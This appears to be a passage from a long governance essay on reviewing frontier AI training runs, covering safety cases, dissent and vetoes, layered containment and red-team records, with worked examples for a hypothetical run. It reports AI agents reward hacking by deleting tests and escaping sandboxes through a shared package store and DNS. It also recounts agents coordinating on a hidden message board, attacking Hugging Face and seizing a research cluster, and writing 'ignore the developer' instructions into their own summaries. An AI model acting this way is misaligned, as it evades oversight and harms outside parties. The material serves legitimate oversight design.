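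In discussing OpenAI's guidelines, thezvi rightly worries about the habit of enumerating risks, since no list is complete and people tend to treat whatever is missing as safe. The reviewers can at least record which hazards they considered and dropped.

### Examine the data, the RL tasks and the graders

Reviewers can inspect the training data before the run starts, but they can't read all of it. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 170,000 years to read the example run's 30 trillion tokens. Reviewers of pre-training data therefore have to check where the data came from, what the filters removed and how well the filters work on samples.

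RL tasks are fewer and need closer attention, because a flawed task can teach bad behaviour directly. For example, a model may have to repair a broken program, with a grader that runs a set of tests and gives a reward if they pass. If the model can edit the tests, the easiest way to get the reward is to delete them. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's author intended. Training then makes the behaviour more likely.

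Under the heading of alignment training, OpenAI recommends that developers use AI agents to find and repair flawed tasks, have people review the data as well, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives one of the fuller accounts of these recommendations.

Human review alone would miss many flawed tasks. Suppose the example run has 100,000 RL tasks and people read a random sample of 500 without finding a flaw. They can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.6% of the tasks are flawed, but that could still be 600 tasks. If the model attempts each of those 2,000 times, it gets 1.2 million chances to earn a reward by cheating.

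Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. OpenAI wants developers to track this and set thresholds for blocking a run, The Indian Express reports. That is sensible, because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, all its other test results are less informative.

OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not see the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. A grader that punished the sentence "I'll delete the tests" might teach the model to leave out the sentence and delete the tests anyway. The people and programs monitoring the run would then lose one of their best warnings. OpenAI makes the same point about monitorability in its November post, where it says that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

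### State the safeguards

Careful preparation of tasks and graders makes bad behaviour less likely. OpenAI's other technical recommendations assume that some will happen anyway.

For containment, developers should secure both the sandboxes and the research infrastructure that hosts them. They should test these protections repeatedly with checkpoints from frontier runs and attack every service the model could reach during training, such as a cache of web pages. OpenAI also wants developers to make records of agents' actions tamper-proof, for instance by using storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes, so that investigators don't end up reading logs that a person or model has edited.

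OpenAI wants a monitoring system that catches a large share of real incidents (high recall). Serious alerts go to a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically.

The run needs this even if the model has done well in tests, because tests can miss rare behaviour. The example run's RL stage produces 10 trillion tokens of attempts, or 200 million attempts at 50,000 tokens each. If the model tries to escape once in a million attempts, it will try about 200 times during the run. A test of 10,000 attempts beforehand would have only a 1% chance of showing the behaviour.

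A monitor with 99% recall would miss two of those 200. If it also raises a false alarm once in every 100,000 attempts, it would produce 2,000 false alarms, or more than 100 a day over an 18.5-day RL stage. Tired staff will start ignoring the alarms, and an automatic pause is useful when they do.

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference is the computing a model does to produce output). The example run uses 8e24 FLOP to write its attempts, so monitoring would add 1.6e24 FLOP, or about $2.8 million.

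### Argue that the remaining risk is acceptable

The safety case brings all this together. *Safety Cases* (2024) is mainly about justifying the deployment of a finished system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable.

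A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Here is a short example for the RL stage:

- **Claim:** No agent in the run can reach the live internet.
- **Argument:** All traffic from the sandboxes passes through one gateway, and the gateway blocks every outside address.
- **Evidence:** The network settings, and the log of a test on May 4 in which testers tried to open outside web pages and failed.

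The evidence in the example covers only web pages. Computers also send DNS queries, which can carry data out, and one of OpenAI's models reached the internet through DNS in September. The claim may be false even though each piece of evidence is true, because the argument assumes that the gateway handles every kind of traffic. When the case sets out the argument separately from the evidence, a reader can find that assumption and ask for another test.

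Claims about the model's character are harder to support. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four claims that Apollo Research, an outside assessor, will test at OpenAI. They include the claims that training gave the models no incentive to subvert oversight and that the safeguards would detect any reasoning behind subversion. These are at least specific enough for someone to find a counterexample.

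*Safety Cases* sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Before pre-training, inability does most of the work, because no computer will execute the model's output. (This doesn't help against thieves.)

The inability argument fails for RL once the checkpoint can solve a fair number of hacking tasks. The trustworthiness argument isn't available either, because training is still changing the model's behaviour, so only the control argument is left. OpenAI reasons similarly in its November post, saying it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain then. The May review therefore depends on the evidence about containment and stopping the run.

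### Dissent, vetoes and the decision

The people who write a safety case usually want the run to go ahead. To correct for this, OpenAI's guidelines call for someone from another team to write a dissenting report. As 卜 describes it, the dissenter looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond.

The events before the July break-in show how a formal dissent could have helped. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next. OpenAI responded to the report that it took security concerns seriously and had internal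 channels for raising them. With a formal dissent, the warning and a written answer to it would have been in the file when somebody approved the tests, though nobody would have been forced to agree with the two employees.

A dissenter also has to feel safe. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the researchers warned this could discourage staff from speaking openly, while the company said that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A developer could make dissent feel safer by rotating the job of dissenter, since colleagues are less likely to resent criticism that someone was assigned to write.

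The safety case and the dissent then go to senior leaders. OpenAI names the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and recommends that each be able to veto the run alone.

The three reviewers with vetoes read the same document and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same flaws. If each had a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and the chances were independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. Because the chances aren't independent, the real figure is probably much closer to 20%. thezvi would spread the vetoes beyond one level of management, to the board and to technical staff. An engineer who knows that the gateway ignores DNS may be a better safeguard than another vice president.

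OpenAI also wants the senior people in charge of a run to be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, with both counting in their performance reviews. This gives the training team a reason to care about safety before anything goes wrong, but the strength of that incentive depends on what else the reviews reward. If a manager's bonus depends mainly on shipping the model in June, including safety in the review won't change much.

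After a run is approved, someone may discover a problem that could invalidate its safety case, such as a new security hole. Under the guidelines, the developer should then immediately start a prepared procedure for pausing every run that relies on that case. Internal oversight bodies should be able to read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check that it is true.

### What OpenAI recommends and what it says it does

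When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected them to change. The company says it now has procedures that match some of them, but others are only recommendations.

| Subject | Recommended in September 2026 | What OpenAI has said it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Complete it before starting or continuing a frontier RL run | Every research job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved one |
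| Containment | Isolate in layers and test with frontier checkpoints | No live internet in frontier training; its strongest models continuously try to break out |
| Monitoring | High recall, with deadlines for answering alerts | Monitors all frontier RL runs and evaluations |
| Alert that nobody resolves | Pause the run automatically if nobody acknowledges it in time | In August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
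| Dissent, vetoes, performance reviews | All three | Putting them into practice in September; no later confirmation known |

The right-hand column lists the company's own statements. The arrangements that could stop a run for reasons other than a technical alarm are also the least confirmed.

OpenAI also holds stage reviews before a model moves into internal and then external deployment. According to its November post, the company evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and asks whether the safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

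Pre-training and RL both belong to the research stage, so a model can go from predicting text to running commands without a review between stages. The safety case for RL has to cover that change.

The guidelines also have a weaker legal footing than OpenAI's formal policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company handles risk under the California and EU rules. Those processes apply to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. A law that requires a company to follow its published framework would probably not cover a promise about dissenting reports made only in a blog post.

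### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic recently postponed the start of a pre-training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, for safety reasons. Its chief executive announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company said that no incident had prompted the delay.

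According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is delaying pre-training of its next AI model by at least six weeks and using the time to review its RL tasks and pre-training data. It has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. If the improvements aren't good enough in January, it will wait longer.

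A pre-training review should be able to produce this kind of decision. But an outsider can't check whether Anthropic has reached the higher standard, because the announcement gives no way to measure it.

METR's list of common elements in frontier AI safety policies includes commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause in such cases and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Amodei now proposes legally required risk assessments when a developer starts training a new frontier model, starts using it internally and releases it. He would also let authorities block training that fails to meet safety standards.

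The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases reviews on a model's measured capabilities, so a new training run can start before any review is due. The company periodically tests models for signs that they are approaching a critical capability level. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before external release. If the model could greatly speed up AI research, the company also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use.

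Neither company's policy can therefore serve as a template for the review field without changes. OpenAI's guidelines come closest for RL, and Anthropic's delay is the better precedent for pre-training.

### Can a safety case for AI be as rigorous as one for a reactor?

Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and people who know those industries doubt that AI developers have copied the difficult parts. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a University of York paper, Morgan (2026) judges the work on frontier AI safety cases against this older tradition and calls for rethinking that work's foundations.

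An engineer can test a valve thousands of times and estimate that it fails once in 10,000 uses. If two such valves fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million uses. Nobody can do this calculation for a sandbox and a monitor. Their failures aren't independent, because an agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be clever enough to fool the monitor. Any estimate would also go out of date with each new model, because models keep getting better at finding weaknesses.

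OpenAI concedes much of this. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. thezvi thinks that even a developer who followed all of the guidelines would not have a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence, but would be far ahead of current practice.

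David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, blames culture more than missing rules. He wants laboratories to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, where redundant systems keep one person's error from becoming a disaster, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. If he is right, a company could complete every part of a safety case and still be careless.

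These criticisms are a good reason not to treat a completed safety case as proof, but a weaker reason to skip it. In the DNS example, a reviewer could find the gap without any failure rates, by reading the argument and asking what it left out. Reviewers should avoid false precision. If nobody can justify "one in 100 million", the document should list the probability as unknown and include the reason the run may proceed anyway.

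### The example run's two review entries

The entries below use the form from the previous section and assume that an engineer did connect the RL environment to an outside service on April 20.

| Entry | Before pre-training | Before RL training |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Start, with added tests at 25% and 50% of pre-training | Change: repair 212 flawed tasks and remove the April 20 connection before starting |
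| Scope | 7.2e25 FLOP of pre-training. Hazards: theft, insider misuse, poisoned data, biological knowledge. Excludes any use of tools | 3.2e25 FLOP of RL from the final pre-training checkpoint. Hazards: escape, reward hacking, hidden reasoning, use of the model's output elsewhere. Excludes use by staff |
| Evidence | Three small runs; forecast loss 1.83; forecast of 10% to 60% on hacking tasks; data filter report; dissent of February 26 and reply | Checkpoint solved 31% of hacking tasks; short RL run; task review by agents and people; dissent of May 5 and reply |
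| Open objection | The capability forecast is too wide to plan the RL stage | Nobody has tested the monitors on attempts longer than 200,000 tokens |
| Tester | Four reviewers, two from outside the training team, all employees | Six reviewers, three from outside the training team, all employees |
| Signatory | Head of safety, who can refuse the run | Research head, head of safety and chief scientist, each with a veto |
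| Date | March 6 | May 8 |
| Void if | Expected total compute rises above 1.2e26 FLOP, the team adds a data source, a checkpoint solves more than 60% of hacking tasks, or anyone gives a checkpoint tools | The team adds a tool, connection or grader, a checkpoint solves more than 50% of hacking tasks, or another project uses the model's output |

The open objections have their own row because readers could easily miss them in a list of evidence. The head of safety accepted the first one in March because the RL review would have a checkpoint to test. The objection about long attempts is more serious, and the reviewers could reasonably add another condition that caps attempts at 200,000 tokens until someone has tested the monitors.

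The RL entry doesn't yet permit the run. Once the team has repaired the tasks and removed the connection, the three signatories have to make and date a new decision. The May 8 entry stays in the record so anyone investigating an incident in June can see what the reviewers knew and what they asked for.

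## Set and justify the containment level

The May review of the example run relied on the barriers around the RL environment, which the containment field describes. There is no common scale for grading such barriers. A biologist who sees "BSL-3" on a laboratory door knows roughly what airflow, clothing and training to expect inside, but "level 3" has no standard meaning for a training run. A company's own terms can also be unclear to outsiders. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that work involving Astra required its strictest level of security safeguards, but it didn't list the levels below it.

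### Theft and escape

A single number also merges two questions: whether an intruder or a disloyal employee can get at the weights, and whether the model, while it runs commands, can reach anything beyond the machines the developer gave it.

A developer can protect its model weights well but contain its agents poorly, or the reverse. It might keep the weights in a guarded building where only a handful of people can copy them, but still let its agents browse the web. Or it might cut its agents off from everything while 500 employees can download the latest checkpoint.

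A limit on outgoing data protects a model's weights much better than it contains an escaping agent. Suppose the example model has 2 trillion weights, including the 400 billion active ones. At two bytes each, a checkpoint takes up 4 terabytes. If the cluster can send out no more than 10 megabytes a second, copying the checkpoint takes over four and a half days, which gives somebody a fair chance of noticing. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in 2025. But an escaping agent needs very little bandwidth. A stolen password might be 40 bytes long and an attack on someone else's server a few thousand, so the same limit would let through thousands of attacks a second.

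The questions of theft and escape overlap in one scenario, where the model copies its own weights to an outside computer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* lists this among the things a sufficiently powerful model could do before its training is complete. A checker still needs different evidence for each risk. For theft, the checker needs to know who has access to the weights and how they could take them, and for escape, where a command can go after the model writes it.

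### The scales people borrow

The best-known containment scale is the four biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 is for microbes that aren't known to make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for agents like the Ebola virus. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features. Scientists first place the organism in one of four risk groups and then choose a biosafety level, often but not always the one with the same number. AI developers could usefully do the same and assess how dangerous a system is separately from how well it is contained.

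The levels barely address theft, which other rules cover. A bigger problem for the analogy is that a virus doesn't look for weaknesses in an air filter, so a laboratory that has contained a strain for ten years has good evidence that it can contain it next year. A model in training may get better at finding weaknesses every week, which would make past containment less reliable evidence.

Biology also has a precedent for registering containment in advance. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material apply to institutions that receive NIH funding for such research. For one large class of experiments, the lead scientist must sign, date and file a registration document describing the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the host organism, any protein to be produced, and the containment conditions. The institution's biosafety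 committee, which must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution, must approve the experiment before it starts.

For some less hazardous work, the scientist may begin on the day of filing. The most sensitive experiments need approval from NIH as well. The hazard of the experiment thus determines whether pre-notification is enough or authorization is required. This seems a better model for RL runs than a FLOP threshold. Cultures of more than 10 litres also have separate containment conditions, because larger volumes are harder to manage. An AI developer that has tested its barriers with 100 agents should be similarly careful about relying on them for 10,000.

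The NIH arrangement depends on something AI lacks, however: published conditions for each level, with which the committee can compare the scientist's entry.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) proposes five levels of security against theft. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Defining each level by the attacker it can withstand is sensible because testers can then imitate that attacker. Some upper-level measures, such as isolating the machines that hold the weights, would also hinder an escaping model. But a developer could earn a high level for its weight storage while RL sandboxes on other machines still had internet access.

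Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels. The level 3 protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were stronger security against theft of the model's weights and measures to stop customers from using the model to make weapons, mainly biological ones. The label therefore covers what a model may be able to do, how well the company guards it and how the company limits its users, but not how far an RL run is isolated. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so a record that cites one of these levels also has to give the policy version. OpenAI's High and Critical levels grade capability and don't indicate how strong the barriers are.

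The 2025 sandboxing toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, comes closest to what the record needs. It grades isolation separately for the tools a model can use, the host computer and the network, so a reader can see where a sandbox is strong and where it is weak. The Institute designed the scheme for evaluations, but a training run also has stored weights, staff with passwords and services that thousands of sandboxes share.

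### What stands between a command and the outside world

The model's command to run a program shows how the layers work. Software passes the command to a sandbox, where the program starts as a restricted process. The operating system lets the process read and change only certain files and denies it administrator privileges.

The process runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the process takes control of that operating system, it still has to break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the physical one. Without virtual machines, many sandboxes may share the core of one operating system, so a flaw there can expose them all.

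The network perimeter comes next and controls where data can travel. Developers who rent machines, or manage their own the way a cloud provider does, also need a cloud perimeter, which controls who can create machines, open storage or change the network's rules. A program that can change those rules can open the network perimeter without having to break through it.

Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that show a system what a program may do, affect all these layers. OpenAI describes an internal task in which a model found that a resource it had been using was missing. The model began exploring other machines that belonged to the employee it was working for, then tried and failed to get into some that belonged to colleagues. OpenAI judged the incident low severity, but nobody had given the model a good reason to look at any of those machines.

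Finally, sandboxes use shared services. An agent that repairs software needs code packages, so the developer provides a store of them. Other services collect logs, check identities or supply saved web pages. Each must accept requests from the sandbox, and many can reach places that the sandbox can't.

Adding barriers lowers the risk that the model escapes, but adding services that the sandbox can use raises it. Suppose the process restriction, the virtual machine and the network perimeter each have a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the model can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the model can get through all three is one in a thousand. If the sandbox can also use eight services with the same 10% chance each, the chance that at least one has an exploitable flaw is 57%, and that flaw may let the model go around several barriers at once. The percentages are invented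 and real flaws are rarely independent, but these opposite effects make an average grade for all the layers meaningless. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the internal use of AI, also recommends layered protection, with each layer addressing particular threats.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and the isolation had failed long before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to RL training runs that began in May and June. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the environments for those runs. It had also tested and validated the sandbox.

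But the sandboxes shared an internal package store, which could reach the internet to fetch software. On May 12 an agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26 an agent used the store to reach the internet.

An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders of the security response in early July didn't know that the message board existed or understand how much it mattered. A monitoring tool also warned of suspicious activity on June 27. Responders traced it to agents using a message board, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

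On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the package store and caused an outage. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed its hacking evaluations. By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and set up a new board.

Over the next few days they searched outside services for answers to their test questions. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and starting on July 11 they broke into the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 19, an alert from OpenAI's monitoring led the company to investigate, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. That was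 eight weeks after the first unintended internet access.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spend six days on its premises examining what had happened, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face. Redwood Research puts the number of agents that the July 8 experiments launched in the tens of thousands, so most took no part. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and supplied fuller data after they pointed out that an earlier set was incomplete.

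A containment field that listed only "no internet access" would have matched the sandbox settings throughout those eight weeks. A separate line for shared services would have forced somebody to record that the package store could reach the internet. Testers would then have known where to look, although the line wouldn't have revealed the store's unknown flaws. The field also needs a line on isolation between agents. An agent that can read another's discoveries doesn't have to find a weakness itself, so 1,200 agents working together pose a very different threat from one working alone.

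The incident also shows when an entry should lapse. After the sightings in late May, nobody could truthfully have renewed the claim that these agents were isolated. In July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted. A safer rule would have treated the rebuilt store as untested and required someone to attack it before the agents did.

The agents' tasks made matters worse. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. So a developer justifying its containment level should consider what the agents will be trying to do and whether they can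 give up.

### OpenAI's redesigned training environment

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. The aim was to ensure that compromising a single workload or service wouldn't be enough to give a model internet access.

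In September a mistake in the DNS settings gave a model limited access anyway. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1 after more work on its defences. The company now says developers should conduct frontier training without any live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of the internet.

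OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, calls the replacement an "offline world". Agents can still use browsers, computers and coding tools, but the web pages they see are saved copies. Agents may communicate only with other agents they are authorized to contact, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Sandboxes restrict what each agent can do, virtual machines separate its work from the physical computer, and network and cloud perimeters surround the whole cluster.

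Training on saved pages is less realistic, because they can't reproduce everything that happens when an agent books a flight on a live website, and OpenAI sells agents for this kind of work. A model trained this way will first use the live web when employees or customers run it. But by then it should have been through more alignment training and a safety review, whereas the models in a research cluster may have completed neither. OpenAI also maintains that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet. For an RL run with a frontier model, keeping half-trained agents away from other people's servers seems worth some loss of realism.

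A training run with "no live internet" can still have some outside connections. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* explains that complete isolation isn't feasible at present because some monitoring and testing needs them. After July, OpenAI had kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI had its own models attack these services, the models found flaws in almost every one, and the flaws gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network rules. The 10% chance of a flaw used in the earlier calculation was evidently too low.

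OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and researchers told Axios that security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The risk also depends on how often agents try to escape. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it worked with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The July agents had neither. A 100-fold reduction would cut the example run's assumed 200 escape attempts to two. The result comes from one kind of task, so the containment entry can mention such instructions but shouldn't count them as a barrier.

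### The example run's containment entry

A usable containment field grades each layer separately, with words that are hard to mistake for somebody else's scale:

- **Closed:** nothing crosses the layer.
- **Restricted:** the layer blocks everything except the exceptions listed beside it.
- **Open:** the layer exists but doesn't block anything by default.
- **Not needed:** the stage has nothing for this layer to hold, and the entry explains why.

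The exceptions matter more than the grade, because most layers of a working cluster will be restricted, and a run with two exceptions is very different from one with forty. If an authority requires a single level, the developer can report the network's grade and attach the rest.

The entry below covers both stages of the example run. The first two rows deal with theft, and the next seven mainly with escape.

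| Layer | Pre-training | RL training |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Restricted: 14 staff; two must approve each copy | Restricted: 31 staff; two must approve each copy |
| Copying data out | Restricted: 10 megabytes a second for the cluster | Restricted: the same limit |
| Process | Not needed: nothing executes the model's output | Restricted: one working folder, no administrator's powers |
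| Virtual machine | Not needed, for the same reason | Restricted: a new machine for each attempt; commands go in and results come out |
| Network | Restricted: logs and staff logins cross the perimeter | Closed to sandboxes, including DNS. Restricted for the cluster: logs and staff logins |
| Cloud account | Restricted: six administrators can create machines or change network rules | Restricted: the same six; sandboxes can't send requests to the provider |
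| Credentials | Restricted: training software can read data and write checkpoints | Restricted: one key per attempt, valid only for the package store and only during that attempt |
| Shared services | Restricted: data store, checkpoint store, log collector | Restricted: package store, saved web pages, graders, log collector, metrics server. Only the log collector has an outside connection |
| Between agents | Not needed: there are no agents | Restricted: no messages or shared files, but attempts share processors |
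| Evidence | Exported settings, access list, list of live connections | The same, plus logs of attempts to cross each layer, by web and by DNS |
| Tester | Two network engineers from outside the training team | Three security engineers from outside the training team |
| Signatory | Head of infrastructure | Head of infrastructure |
| Date | March 5 | May 13 |
| Void if | Anyone adds a connection or group of users, or executes the model's output on the cluster | Anyone adds a connection, service, tool or group of users; an agent crosses any layer; a checkpoint solves more than 50% of the hacking tasks |

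The pre-training entry doesn't cover the hacking tests at 25% and 50%. Those tests execute commands, so they run on a separate test cluster with its own entry. Protection against theft has to be in place from the first useful checkpoint. It gets weaker in the RL stage, when 31 people can read the weights instead of 14. The reviewers should ask whether all 17 additional people need that access.

Each of the RL layers has to be strong because the checkpoint already solves 31% of the hacking tasks, and further training should raise that figure. The 50% limit makes the entry depend on the model's ability as well as on the barriers. If a later checkpoint exceeds the limit, the containment may be unchanged since May 13, but the evidence for it will come from tests against a weaker model.

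The virtual machine row will be hard to honour because the run makes 200 million attempts in 18.5 days, which means the cluster has to create about 125 new machines a second. An engineer trying to save time may well suggest using each machine for several attempts. An agent could then find files left from an earlier attempt, and the row on isolation between agents would no longer be true either.

The reference to shared processors discloses a weakness in the example run's containment. In OpenAI's tests, agents on separate machines exchanged information through shared hardware. The developer could give every attempt its own processor, at a much higher cost, or accept the risk and watch for signs of communication. The entry would look stronger if it left out the shared processors, but reviewers would then be unable to choose between these options.

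### One new connection

The RL entry of May 13 replaced one that the head of infrastructure had signed on April 17. The earlier entry listed four shared services and was accurate when signed. On April 20 an engineer connected the environment to an outside company's metrics service to get better graphs of the short RL run. The change took ten minutes, and the engineer thought of the service as a reporting tool unrelated to containment.

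The new connection let the sandboxes reach a service on the internet without changing any of the barriers. It bypassed the gateway that handled the sandboxes' other traffic, so the gateway's settings still showed every outside address as blocked. When testers tried to open outside web pages on May 4, they failed, just as they would have in April. All the evidence attached to the entry was still genuine.

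Someone found the connection before the May 8 review by listing the cluster's live connections and comparing them with the four services in the entry. Rereading the settings or repeating the old test would have missed it, so the later entry includes the list of live connections as evidence.

The team removed the connection on May 11 and set up a metrics server inside the cluster, so staff can view the graphs without sending data out. The server accepts data from every sandbox, so it could become a way to pass messages between sandboxes, as OpenAI's package store did. The testers attacked it along with the other services on May 12, and the head of infrastructure added it to the list before signing.

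## Record what red-teaming has and has not covered

Three security engineers attacked the example run's shared services on May 12, the day before the head of infrastructure signed the containment entry. That entry names the testers but omits how long they tried, what they knew about the system and what they didn't test, so the red-team status has to include those facts.

Red-teamers can be people or AI, as OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains. On the first day of a run there is no finished model to attack, so a developer who writes "red-teamed" in the record has to specify what the word refers to.

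### What testers can attack before the run

The previous model is the easiest one to red-team. Its behavior gives some indication of how the next model will behave, especially if the developer reuses the same RL tasks. But GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, so a developer can't assume that a good result for one model will hold for the next.

Early checkpoints are more similar to the finished model. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers checkpoints of its o1 models from different stages of training, with safeguards at varying levels of completion. Testers can also compare several checkpoints to see whether an unwanted behavior is getting worse.

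The sandbox and its services are complete before the run, so testers can attack them with the strongest models available. They can also try reward hacking on the RL tasks and graders. Failures from other training runs suggest where to look. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes how models concealed mistakes, made up missing historical data and hid differences between versions of their source material during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. A grader that checks only whether a report looks complete would reward all three behaviors.

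In another of the six incidents, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote suspicious instructions into 27 of its own context summaries, the notes a model makes for itself when a task no longer fits in its working memory. Some of these instructions were to ignore the developer's messages. Testers can plant a similar instruction in a summary and see whether the checkpoint follows it.

Red teams can easily forget to test staff procedures. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue despite a warning that they had traced to the agents' message board. Testers can send the on-call engineer a realistic false alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, or write to an administrator in a colleague's name and ask for an outside connection for just an hour.

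### Five status values

Each target needs its own status, because a developer may have attacked the sandbox for a month and the graders not at all. Five values are enough:

- **Planned:** nobody has started. The entry names the testers and the date by which they will finish.
- **Under way:** testers have started. The entry gives their effort so far and any serious finding.
- **Done, findings open:** testers have completed the planned effort, but at least one problem remains. Each problem has a severity, a person responsible for it and a deadline.
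- **Done, findings closed:** the testers have repeated every successful attack on the repaired system, and all of them failed.
- **Void:** the target has changed since the test. The entry gives the change and its date.

A red-team status of "findings closed" can be much weaker evidence of safety than "findings open". A team that spends an afternoon on a sandbox and finds nothing can report "findings closed", while a team that spends three months and finds 30 flaws may still be repairing the last one. The status is therefore of little use unless the entry also records the target, its version, the testers, their access, their effort and their findings.

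The testers' variety and their ties to the developer both matter. The Frontier Model Forum lists internal safety teams, external red teams, programmes that give researchers access, bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) and exercises in which one team attacks while another defends. Governments also do some of this work. For example, OpenAI has had CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, red-team the security of its agent products.

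What a failed attack shows depends on the tester's access. An agent with the source code might succeed where a tester with only a customer's account failed. Effort is best recorded in tester-days for people and in tokens for AI agents, since nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other.

Open findings need deadlines that are short relative to the length of the run. OpenAI's new process for disclosing incidents, as Asianet Newsable describes it, allows six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer. In the example run, a developer that gave itself 12 business days to deal with a finding could use up 16 of the RL stage's 18.5 calendar days.

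### OpenAI's attack on its own training environment

In August 2026, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments. A month later, a mistake in the DNS settings let a model reach the internet anyway. In October, the company described a much larger effort.

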